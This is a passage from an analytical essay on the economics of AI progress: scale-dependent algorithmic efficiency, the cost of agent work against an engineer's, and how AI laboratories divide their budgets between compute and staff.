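where C is training compute and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's loss therefore falls faster as compute grows, and its advantage widens. To reach one level of loss it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and to reach a lower level it needed 29 times less. With these exponents, tenfold more compute roughly doubles the advantage.

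A correction to how developers divide training compute between model size and data also matters more at larger scales, making little difference in some small training runs but a large one in the biggest. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had led developers to make models too big for their training data. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed with a model called Chinchilla that size and data should grow together.

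Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, the gains are:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers;
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction;
- 2.6-fold from everything else, including the twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models.

Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. A factor of about 1,309 depends on scale, and the remaining factor of 2.6 does not. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930-fold for the total and 2,700-fold for the scale-dependent part, which some later work still uses, but the remainder was the same.

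### What happens if compute stops growing

Suppose a laboratory switched to Transformers in 2018 and then trained a bigger model every year without changing its software. Its lead over an LSTM trained to the same performance would keep growing, so a standard estimate would show steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern models with growing compute improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. The yearly gain over LSTMs would stop if compute stopped growing.

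The scale-independent gain of 2.6-fold over 11 years is only about 9% a year. This rate understates progress with compute held fixed, because it excludes the gain from inventing the Transformer. Someone who discovered the Transformer while compute was fixed would still have gained its full advantage at that scale, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Progress would fall to 9% a year only if nobody made another discovery of that kind.

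Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's earlier figures to estimate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the historical growth in compute, but would have risen 155-fold with compute held at 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain still comes from the switch to Transformers, so sustaining this rate would require a breakthrough of that size about every eight years.

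Fixed compute could also slow discovery, because researchers who run only small experiments may miss innovations that pay off only in large models. On the other hand, Forethought points out that if each new scale opens up its own set of possible improvements, past progress at smaller scales is a poor guide to future progress. If a software explosion began with very large computers, many improvements might be available that nobody could have found earlier.

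### Objections and the part played by data

The main weakness of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is the length of its extrapolation. Its LSTM experiments stop below 10<sup>17</sup> operations, and it projects the results to about 10<sup>22</sup>. When Gundlach and colleagues vary the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Making the same adjustment a different way gives a range of 17-fold to over 2 million-fold. They also acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments give good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they don't show how large it was by 2023.

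The scale-independent part could be smaller than 2.6-fold. Forethought cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. One found a sevenfold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10<sup>20</sup>. Counting mixture-of-experts as scale-dependent would leave a scale-independent gain of only about 1.3-fold over 11 years.

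In the Epoch AI review, Ho objects that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most progress comes from using old innovations at larger scale. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, and they measured how well models predict a fixed body of text. Better training data may improve that prediction only slightly while making a model much better at useful tasks.

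Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data had been the main source of improvement, but that algorithms seemed to be starting to contribute more. Labs have replaced raw web text with filtered, often machine-written material aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published language model design and a public text dataset, then trained models using different combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10<sup>19</sup> operations of training compute, six years of better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and six years of better model design improved it 3.7-fold. These gains overlap, so changing both together improved efficiency only about 15-fold,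 or 1.57-fold a year, rather than 12 × 3.7 = 44-fold.

Patel and Han's result is useful here because it holds compute fixed and starts after the Transformer was already in use. Progress of 57% a year under those conditions is much faster than 9%. The estimate may still be too low for a leading laboratory, because they used only public methods and left out synthetic data, expert-written data and all of post-training. It may also be too high for large models, because small models need more selective training data, while large ones can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. One study that Forethought cites found that with enough compute it is best not to filter the data at all.

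Gains from better data are also limited. Most of the collections in the experiment are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve their selections only so much. Further gains would have to come from new material, much of it written by AI, and Patel and Han did not test how well such material works.

### Comparing the rates

Log points make growth rates this different easier to compare. The rate in log points is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor, and the gain after *t* years is *e*<sup>rate × *t*</sup>. If software becomes 3.22 times as efficient each year, its efficiency grows by ln(3.22) = 1.17 log points a year. After five years, it is about 350 times as efficient (*e*<sup>5.85</sup>). At 0.09 log points a year, it would be about 1.6 times as efficient after five years (*e*<sup>0.45</sup>).

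| What the estimate covers | Source | Log points a year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, scale-independent part only | Gundlach and colleagues | 0.09 | 1.6-fold |
| Training, small models, including data | Patel and Han | 0.45 | 9.5-fold |
| Training, with growing compute | Gundlach and colleagues | 0.74 | 40-fold |
| Training, image recognition | Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.92 | 100-fold |
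| Training, language models | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 0.99 | 140-fold |
| Inference, open-weight models | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.17 | 350-fold |
| Training, including post-training | Ho's best guess | 2.30 | 100,000-fold |

Tadepalli averages four of these rates, giving half the weight to the inference estimate of 1.17 and a sixth each to 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The result is 0.92 log points a year, with a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02. The 0.09 estimate falls far below that range because the method averages the uncertainty reported for each estimate and ignores how much the estimates differ. The range is therefore probably too narrow. This matters because the efficiency rate is already the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's forecast of an explosion.

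The rates of 0.09 and 1.17 can both be correct, because 0.09 covers training and excludes the period's biggest discoveries, better data and post-training, while 1.17 covers inference and includes savings that developers got by training ever larger models. A software intelligence explosion depends on how fast inference efficiency would grow if the total stock of chips were fixed, and nobody has measured that.

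The closest evidence comes from training small models. Patel and Han's experiment gives 0.45 log points a year, and the nanochat comparison gives about 0.66 after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. If large models improved at similar rates, software would become roughly 10 to 27 times as efficient in five years without any growth in compute. That is much more than 1.6-fold and much less than 350-fold.

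If inference efficiency grew by 1.17 log points a year, a fixed stock of chips could run a hundred times as many AI researchers after about four years. At 0.09 log points a year, it would take 51 years. The training estimates are instead relevant to how capable those researchers are. A company that buys AI labour at market prices also benefits from cheaper hardware and competition, so the overall price falls of about 5-fold to 12-fold a year on science and mathematics questions are more relevant to it.

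## Is an hour of AI work cheaper than an hour of an engineer's?

AI work is usually much cheaper than an engineer's when an agent can do the job reliably and people can check the result quickly. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, running code and using other tools. The cost advantage shrinks as tasks get longer, and an engineer can still cost less on work that is long or hard to check.

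Hourly prices are hard to compare because some sources define an hour of AI work as an hour the agent spends running, and others as the amount of work that takes a person an hour. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that runs for an hour may therefore do work that would take a person several hours, but it may also fail and produce nothing useful. Comparing the price of a finished piece of work avoids this problem.

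### Cost per accepted result

The price of a finished piece of work depends on what each attempt costs, what it costs to check, and how often it succeeds:

cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of human review) ÷ chance of success

Suppose a job takes an engineer eight hours at $120 an hour. An AI agent can attempt it for $40, the engineer spends 15 minutes ($30) reviewing each attempt, and half the attempts succeed. (These figures are invented.) An accepted result takes two attempts on average, so it costs 2 × ($40 + $30) = $140, compared with 8 × $120 = $960 if the engineer does the job.

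The formula treats every new attempt as equally likely to succeed, but an agent that fails once may lack some ability the job requires and fail every time. A company could instead try the agent once and give the failures to an engineer. The average cost would then be $70 + 0.5 × $960 = $550, still well below $960. Under either approach, trying the agent saves money if its chance of success is higher than $70 ÷ $960, or about 7%.

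Review can cost more than the attempt. If the engineer in the example needed four hours to check each result instead of 15 minutes, an accepted result would cost ($40 + $480) ÷ 0.5 = $1,040, and doing the task without the agent would be cheaper. Time spent helping the agent also adds to the cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

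Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as its model Claude writes it. AI can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic found that an automated check of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People would still have to find the other two-thirds, and the formula does not include the damage from errors that everyone misses.

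A higher success rate lowers the cost per accepted result even if prices stay the same. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave Claude, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. If the cost of attempts and reviews didn't change, the cost per accepted result fell by about two-thirds. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so engineers may accept a smaller share of the work.

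### When the answer flips

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Suppose the agent in the example has a time horizon of eight hours and the same chance of going wrong in each hour's worth of work. Its chance of success then halves with every eight hours added to the task. If the costs of an attempt and a review grow in proportion to the task's length, the comparison looks like this:

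| Length of task | Chance of success | Agent's cost per accepted result | Engineer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | $140 | $960 |
| 16 hours | 25% | $560 | $1,920 |
| 24 hours | 12.5% | $1,680 | $2,880 |
| 32 hours | 6.25% | $4,480 | $3,840 |
| 40 hours | 3.1% | $11,200 | $4,800 |

The engineer becomes cheaper for tasks longer than about 30 hours. Even if the agent ran for free, this threshold would rise only to 40 hours, because reviewing the agent's failures would still cost money. Doubling the agent's time horizon to 16 hours would raise the threshold to 60 hours.

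Anthropic estimates that time horizons grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3, in March 2024, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, two years later. If success rates fall with task length roughly as the example assumes, this growth has done far more than falling prices to widen the range of jobs for which agents are the cheaper choice.

A company can also divide a long job into shorter ones. Four eight-hour tasks, each reviewed separately, would cost $560 (4 × $140), compared with $4,480 for a single 32-hour task. This works only if somebody can specify the parts in advance and tell whether each one is right, which is easier for a routine software upgrade than for research in which the second step depends on the result of the first.

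Published time horizons do not measure what the work costs. METR gives each model enough tokens for its success rate to stop rising, so it measures what the model can do with a generous budget. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) describes an alternative, which is to fix a score and find the lowest cost of reaching it. If the model can't reach that score at any price, the measure has no finite value.

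### Do agents cost more per hour on longer tasks?

The table is based on the assumption that attempting a 16-hour task costs twice as much as attempting an eight-hour one. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), argued that costs rise faster than task length. He used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the money spent on tokens. He divided the cost by the time horizon to get a rate per hour of human work, and compared it with an engineer's $120 an hour.

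The models were cheap at their most economical point, ranging from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. They became much more expensive near the limit of their ability:

- Grok 4 rose from $0.40 to $13 an hour;
- GPT-5 rose from $13 for 45-minute tasks to $120 for two-hour tasks;
- o3 reached $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half.

A model fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so on these figures GPT-5 would cost about $480 per success on two-hour tasks, twice as much as an engineer. Ord concluded that the time-horizon trend partly reflects rising spending on inference, and that practical use of agents will increasingly lag behind the trend. He warned that the chart covered few models and that METR's price estimates for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

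Ord's method probably also overstates the cost because the chart shows the most an agent could spend on any one task, which is much more than it spends on a typical one. Raising the limit helps the agent finish a few very long tasks, and those successes raise its estimated time horizon. Ord's calculation then divides a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a time horizon of about two hours.

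Token counts from METR's own runs imply much lower costs. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, although it needs a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. Across successive leading models, successful runs near the time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, and that share has not risen as time horizons have grown. At $120 an hour for a person, an hour's worth of work would cost $3.60, or about $7 if every success came with one equally expensive failure.

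That figure is still optimistic. Agents may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for their length, and METR's tests are scored automatically, so nobody has to pay for a review. But the gap between $7 and $120 is large enough that token prices alone are unlikely to stop people from using agents on tasks like these.

### Agents and people on the same problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents and people worked on the same research problem, which was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, many of which are wrong, and the researcher looks for a training method that makes it perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 means the method fully achieves that goal.

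Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude then worked for five more days, about 800 agent-hours in total, and closed 97%. Anthropic puts the cost at roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the agents' tokens and the compute for their experiments.

The agents' hourly rate is less than a fifth of an engineer's, but their total bill was higher if the two researchers worked eight-hour days at $120 an hour. On that assumption, the researchers' time cost about $13,400, excluding any compute they used. The agents cost $18,000, about a third more, and got a much better result. The same $18,000 would have paid for roughly another nine days of work from each researcher, and the study does not show how far they would have got.

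The problem also suited the agents. People had chosen it and written the scoring rule, so an agent could test an idea and learn at once whether it had worked. Checking the results cost almost nothing. The experiments used small open models, the larger with 4 billion parameters, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic sells.

A follow-up in August gave better evidence that such work can be useful at full scale. Claude Sonnet 5 agents looked for ways to correct bad behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours they found a method that closed 65% of the model's safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The problem was different from the one in April, and the agents again had a score to aim at.

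METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Skilled people had already worked on the problem for two years. Contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated how much human labour further progress takes by interviewing two leading contributors and having a language model judge the effort behind each improvement. Its estimate was about 16 hours of work for each 1% reduction in training time, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, which is roughly a junior AI researcher's pay.

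METR then had six models work on the code from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR measured their solutions again. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

METR compares these results with people's using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. This horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

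The agents did well at first and then ran out of useful ideas. METR compares this to picking apples, because an agent can reach only some of the improvements, and spending more money after it has found them brings little. Running the agent again does not help much, since it mostly finds the same improvements. Repeated failures like this make the simple formula too generous.

The competition's maintainer thought that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's were fit to merge, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". At METR's rate for human labour, the mergeable work was worth about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and about $1,250 for GPT-5.5. Hiring a person to do it would have cost less than spending the full $10,000 on either agent.

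METR's comparison depends on an uncertain estimate of human labour and a wasteful set-up for the agents. If a 1% improvement takes only $1,000 of human labour, the two agents' expenditure horizons drop to $120 and $160. If it takes $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, and a higher estimate would favour the agents. The agents also wasted money on compute, because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The two contributors METR interviewed spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on compute for all their records, about $280 a record. A better set-up would make the agents cheaper, but METR doubts they would find many more improvements.

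The agents in METR's test were far better than models a year older, which found nothing. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the expenditure horizons of the best current models are probably longer.

### The size of an AI workforce and the price of a workday

Chan and colleagues estimate that there could be 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, allotting each 500,000 tokens a day. That implies that AI labour costs almost nothing. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, each AI researcher would cost $5 a day. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 60 cents an hour, or half a percent of an engineer's wage.

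OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes these sums as computing costs, but OpenAI calculated them at API prices, the prices it charges outside customers. Its own cost of running the models is presumably lower.

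By Hanson's argument about forgone rent, API prices are still a reasonable measure of what the work costs OpenAI when chips are scarce. By that measure, the median researcher's agents cost less than an engineer's $960 a day, and the heaviest users' agents cost more than seven times as much.

OpenAI's figures also give a rough price for an agent-hour. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another 40% use at least $600, the average is at least 0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940. The research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday therefore costs at least about $300, or $38 an hour, assuming all these figures describe the same group of people. This is of the same order as the $22 in Anthropic's study, and both are well below $120.

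At $10 per million tokens, $300 buys 30 million tokens, which is 60 times the 500,000 that Chan and colleagues allow for a researcher-day and six times the top of their range. One likely reason for the gap is that they count only the tokens that models wrote. A working agent also reads code, documents and the record of its own earlier steps, often many times, and customers pay for those tokens too. The 500,000 figure also comes from runs of older models, and newer models often reason for longer.

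If an agent uses 30 million tokens per workday, OpenAI's capacity of 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day would support about 330,000 agents instead of 20 million. This estimate may be too low, because agents work faster than people and a higher token price would mean fewer tokens for the same money. It may also be too high, because agents still need supervision and AI with expert ability might cost more to run than current models. Even 330,000 agents would be about a hundred times the few thousand researchers at the leading companies.

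### Why bills rise while AI work gets cheaper

Some companies now spend more on AI than they expected, and a few spend more on it than on staff. In April 2026, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that the cost of his team's compute was "far beyond the costs of the employees". Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) presented this as a sign that human labour might be more cost-efficient. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’*, reported that human labour was still cheaper.

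Catanzaro's remark doesn't support that conclusion. It is good evidence of how research teams divide their budgets, but very weak evidence of the price of AI labour. *With AI, Headline isn’t the story* (2026) points out that his team does advanced research on AI models, so its compute bill would naturally be larger than its payroll. Much of that compute presumably goes into training and experiments that no number of engineers could do by hand. A team can therefore spend ten times as much on compute as on salaries even if an hour of AI labour costs a tenth as much as an hour of an engineer's time.

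Rogelberg also cites a 2024 MIT study, which found that automation would be cost-effective in only 23% of the roles where vision is a main part of the work. The study covered visual work and came out before coding agents were widely used, so it is weak evidence about engineers.

Uber's experience is more relevant, because the company uses AI to write software. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said in April that the budget he thought he would need was "blown away already" after the company started using coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Fortune (2026) describes the combination of cheaper tokens and bigger bills as an emerging paradox.

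A company's AI bill can rise even as the price of each task falls, because engineers may give agents more work. Suppose the price of a task falls from $10 to $2 and engineers go from giving agents five tasks a day to giving them 50. The daily bill doubles from $50 to $100. Whether the company gains depends on what the extra tasks are worth. Some are jobs it would never have paid an engineer to do, such as clearing up old code or trying several approaches at once. Others may be close to worthless, especially where managers reward AI use for its own sake. Fortune reports that one company had ranked its teams by how much they used AI tools.

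Bills can also differ from costs because of how AI companies charge. Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance whom Rogelberg interviewed, thinks that flat subscription fees do not cover the cost of serving heavy users. He expects companies to move to charging by use. Lee calls the current situation "a short-term mismatch" and cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost over 90% less within four years. At that rate, the cost of running a model of a given size would fall about 1.8-fold a year. The price of a given level of ability has recently fallen faster, because smaller models can now do what only large ones could before.

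### Two earlier forecasts

Before there were useful agents, people who thought about this question mostly expected the price of running an AI to be the obstacle. *Billion Dollar Bots* (Miller, 2008), written for the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, imagined a group with $300 million to spend on creating the first brain emulation, or "bot". The group would rent computing power at off-peak times, and if it needed only a thousand hours, it could use about $3 billion worth of hardware. Miller thought firms and rich individuals would accept a large loss for the prestige of being first.

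Miller also guessed that the first bot would take ten seconds to think as much as a person does in one. A thousand hours of computing would then produce the equivalent of a hundred hours of human thought, at $3 million per hour of thought. Reaching $120 would take a 25,000-fold fall in price, or between 14 and 15 halvings. If the fall came entirely from better chips, it would take about 25 years at the current doubling time of 1.7 years for performance per dollar. Miller therefore expected a long period in which everybody knew that cheap bots were coming and governments spent trillions trying to get them first.

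Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated a 16% chance that by 2043 AI able to do a person's work would run for less than $25 an hour, assuming researchers had already found the necessary algorithms and a way for the AI to learn faster than people do. They multiplied this by their probabilities for nine other conditions to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

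They estimated that the human brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, and thought it 80% likely that human-level AI would need an amount within four orders of magnitude of that. They also judged computer hardware to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years. The price would therefore stay too high unless the software needed far less computation than a brain.

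For the work that agents can do, AI has so far needed far less computing power than the brain is estimated to use. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so matching even the lower estimate for the brain would take 100,000 of them. Renting that many at September's price of $3.28 an hour each would cost $328,000 an hour. OpenAI's agents cost about $38 an hour, nearly four orders of magnitude less, and that price presumably includes a profit.

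This doesn't settle the forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were asking about AI that can do nearly all valuable work, and a system that could replace a person entirely might need much more compute than current agents. But the price of AI labour has not followed the path Miller expected, in which a machine able to do everything a person can would start out enormously expensive and become affordable as chips improved. Agents were cheap from the start on the short tasks they could do, and they have since become able to do longer ones at a similar fraction of the human price.

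## When does a laboratory gain more from hiring an engineer than from buying compute?

A laboratory can divide its budget between engineers and compute using the usual economic rule of spending on whichever adds more output per dollar. Each additional engineer or chip normally adds less than the one before, so the laboratory shifts money toward the better buy until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount.

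### The break-even saving

One way for an engineer to pay for themselves is to make software more efficient, so that the laboratory gets the same work from less compute. The saving has to be at least as large as the engineer's cost:

break-even saving = yearly cost of the engineer ÷ yearly compute budget

An engineer who costs $1 million a year breaks even by saving 0.005% of a $20 billion compute budget, or 5% of a $20 million one. A laboratory with a thousand times the compute budget can therefore afford to hire people for percentage improvements a thousand times smaller.

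The larger budget is close to what a leading laboratory now spends. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, a rate of about $18 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Its employees, including those who are not engineers, cost an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter, or nearly $1.3 million a year (Kabir, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, 2026).

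Pay is often the smaller part of what a researcher costs, because researchers need compute for experiments. Suppose the laboratory with the $20 billion budget spends half of it on research and has 2,000 researchers (an invented number), so that each uses $5 million of compute a year. A new hire with the same allowance costs $6 million in pay and compute, and has to save 0.03% of the budget to cover that, six times as much as before. If the laboratory buys no extra chips, the new hire's experiments displace other people's, and hiring is worthwhile only if the new experiments are better than the ones they replace or need less compute.

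Returns also fall with each hire. Suppose the first engineer finds a way to save 1% of compute, the second saves half a percent, and the *n*th saves 1% ÷ *n*. With a $20 billion budget, the *n*th engineer saves $200 million ÷ *n*, so at $1 million each the laboratory should stop at 200. Together they save about 5.9% of the budget, or $1.2 billion, for $200 million in pay. The average engineer saves about six times their cost but the last one breaks even, so the average is a poor guide to whether to hire another. If each hire costs $6 million, the laboratory should stop at 33. With a $20 million budget, even the first engineer would save only $200,000, less than they cost. Small companies still hire engineers to build their products.

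The value of a saving depends on the price of the compute it replaces, which may be well above average. Anthropic's compute under short-term commitments cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, and "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year deals, according to its amended share-sale filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). An engineer who frees some chips lets the company rent less of this expensive compute. Dividing pay by the average compute bill therefore makes hiring the engineer look slightly less worthwhile than it is.

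### A production function for research

The break-even calculation treats an engineer as someone who saves compute. Economists use a production function to describe the more general case, in which people and compute produce research together. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard one to AI laboratories:

F = (γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

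F is effective research effort, K is compute for research, L is labour, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on compute. Doubling both K and L doubles F. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the same at every mix of K and L, so the formula is called the constant-elasticity production function. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where its limit, K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>, is used instead.

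Let *p* be the price of a unit of compute and *w* the wage. The cheapest mix follows in three steps.

1. A little more compute adds γ(F/K)<sup>1/σ</sup> to research effort per unit, and a little more labour adds (1 − γ)(F/L)<sup>1/σ</sup>.
2. Dividing the first by *p* and the second by *w* gives the effort that a dollar of each buys. At the cheapest mix these are equal.
3. Rearranging gives K/L = [γ/(1 − γ) × *w*/*p*]<sup>σ</sup>.

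The last line shows how the laboratory should respond when prices change. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, the ratio of compute to staff rises by a factor of 2<sup>σ</sup>. For a laboratory that starts by spending equal sums on each:

| σ | Compute per person | Compute's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises 1.4-fold | falls from 50% to 41% |
| 1 | doubles | stays at 50% |
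| 2 | rises fourfold | rises from 50% to 67% |

With σ at 2, cheap experiments replace careful thought, so a team that used to argue about which of ten ideas deserved a test can test all ten. With σ at 0.5, a researcher can make only limited use of extra chips, so the laboratory spends some of the money it saves on people. Compute per person rises in all three cases, so learning anything about σ requires knowing how spending shifted and what happened to prices.

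The price of compute can be measured per operation or per experiment. Whitfill and Wu gathered data on wages, headcounts and chip rental rates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, the price of an operation fell dramatically relative to wages. But if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, the relevant price is that of one such experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew faster than operations got cheaper. The same budgets imply an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) well above 1 using the price per operation, and close to 0 using the price per experiment.

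### How laboratories divide their money

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026, come from their financial documents. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections, which don't separate staff from other costs.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
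|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

MiniMax spent about three dollars on research and training compute for every dollar on staff. That doesn't make compute the better buy. If σ were 1 and MiniMax had chosen the cheapest mix, γ would be 0.75. Ten percent more compute would then add 7.4% to research effort, and ten percent more staff would add 2.4%. But the extra compute would also cost three times as much as the extra staff, so a dollar would buy about the same amount of either. (The calculation also treats all of MiniMax's staff as researchers, which they surely aren't.)

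Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final training runs for released models. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, AI-generated training data and other research. Whitfill and Wu used a press report that gave a very different split, with one dollar of research compute for every three dollars of training compute. The two estimates presumably define "training" differently. If Epoch AI's is more accurate, good judgement about which experiments to run affects nine times as much spending as a more efficient final run does.

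Inference has since taken a larger share. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, which Epoch AI thinks excludes Microsoft's cost of running OpenAI's models in its own products. By 2025, OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly triple the year before.

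OpenAI's spending on people is less clear. The company spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion of that spending went on research and development, according to a Chinese financial news report, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (财联社, 2026). Epoch AI's projection for research compute that year is about $9 billion. That leaves around $10 billion for researchers' pay, stock awards and everything else in the research budget, so people may have cost OpenAI about as much as research compute did. I would not put much weight on this estimate, because it subtracts a projection from audited accounts.

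By late 2026, staff were a small part of Anthropic's costs. Its operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and Kabir puts employee compensation at $1.7 billion, or about 10%.

### What pay offers reveal

Competition for researchers has pushed yearly pay at the top companies above $1 million, and a few offers have been far higher. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after one year, in September 2026.

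The break-even rule makes such an offer less strange. Suppose a laboratory spends $50 billion a year on compute and pays a researcher $1 billion over four years. To break even, the researcher has to save 0.5% of compute each year. If software efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, as the estimate for open-weight models suggests, ordinary progress saves that much in about a day and a half. At the slower rate of 57% a year that Patel and Han measured in small models, it takes about four days. At either rate, the researcher is worth the money if their ideas keep the laboratory a week ahead of where it would otherwise be.

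A company may also offer someone more than the value they add to research, to keep them away from a competitor, learn how a competitor works, or attract other recruits. Such offers are good evidence that companies think the best researchers are worth a noticeable fraction of a compute budget. But only a few people get them, so they are weak evidence about the value of one more ordinary engineer.

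The wealth of Anthropic's staff is even weaker evidence of what it costs to hire an engineer. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reports that the average employee stood to be worth over $40 million at the company's share sale, and at least 400 early hires $100 million or more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reaches a similar average by dividing the value of shares tied to staff awards among about 5,300 employees, before subtracting what option holders must pay for their shares. Much of that wealth presumably comes from the rise in the share price after the company made the awards. A new recruit receives shares at today's price, so the cost to compare with compute is the value of the new award at that price.

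### When the engineer is an AI agent

A human engineer takes money from the compute budget, but an AI agent takes the chips themselves. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as

L = H + A × K<sub>inf</sub> ÷ c

where H is human staff, K<sub>inf</sub> is the compute that runs AI researchers, A is software efficiency and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs when A is 1. An AI researcher's "wage" is therefore c ÷ A units of compute. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips should move them from experiments to agents until one more chip would add the same amount to research in either use.

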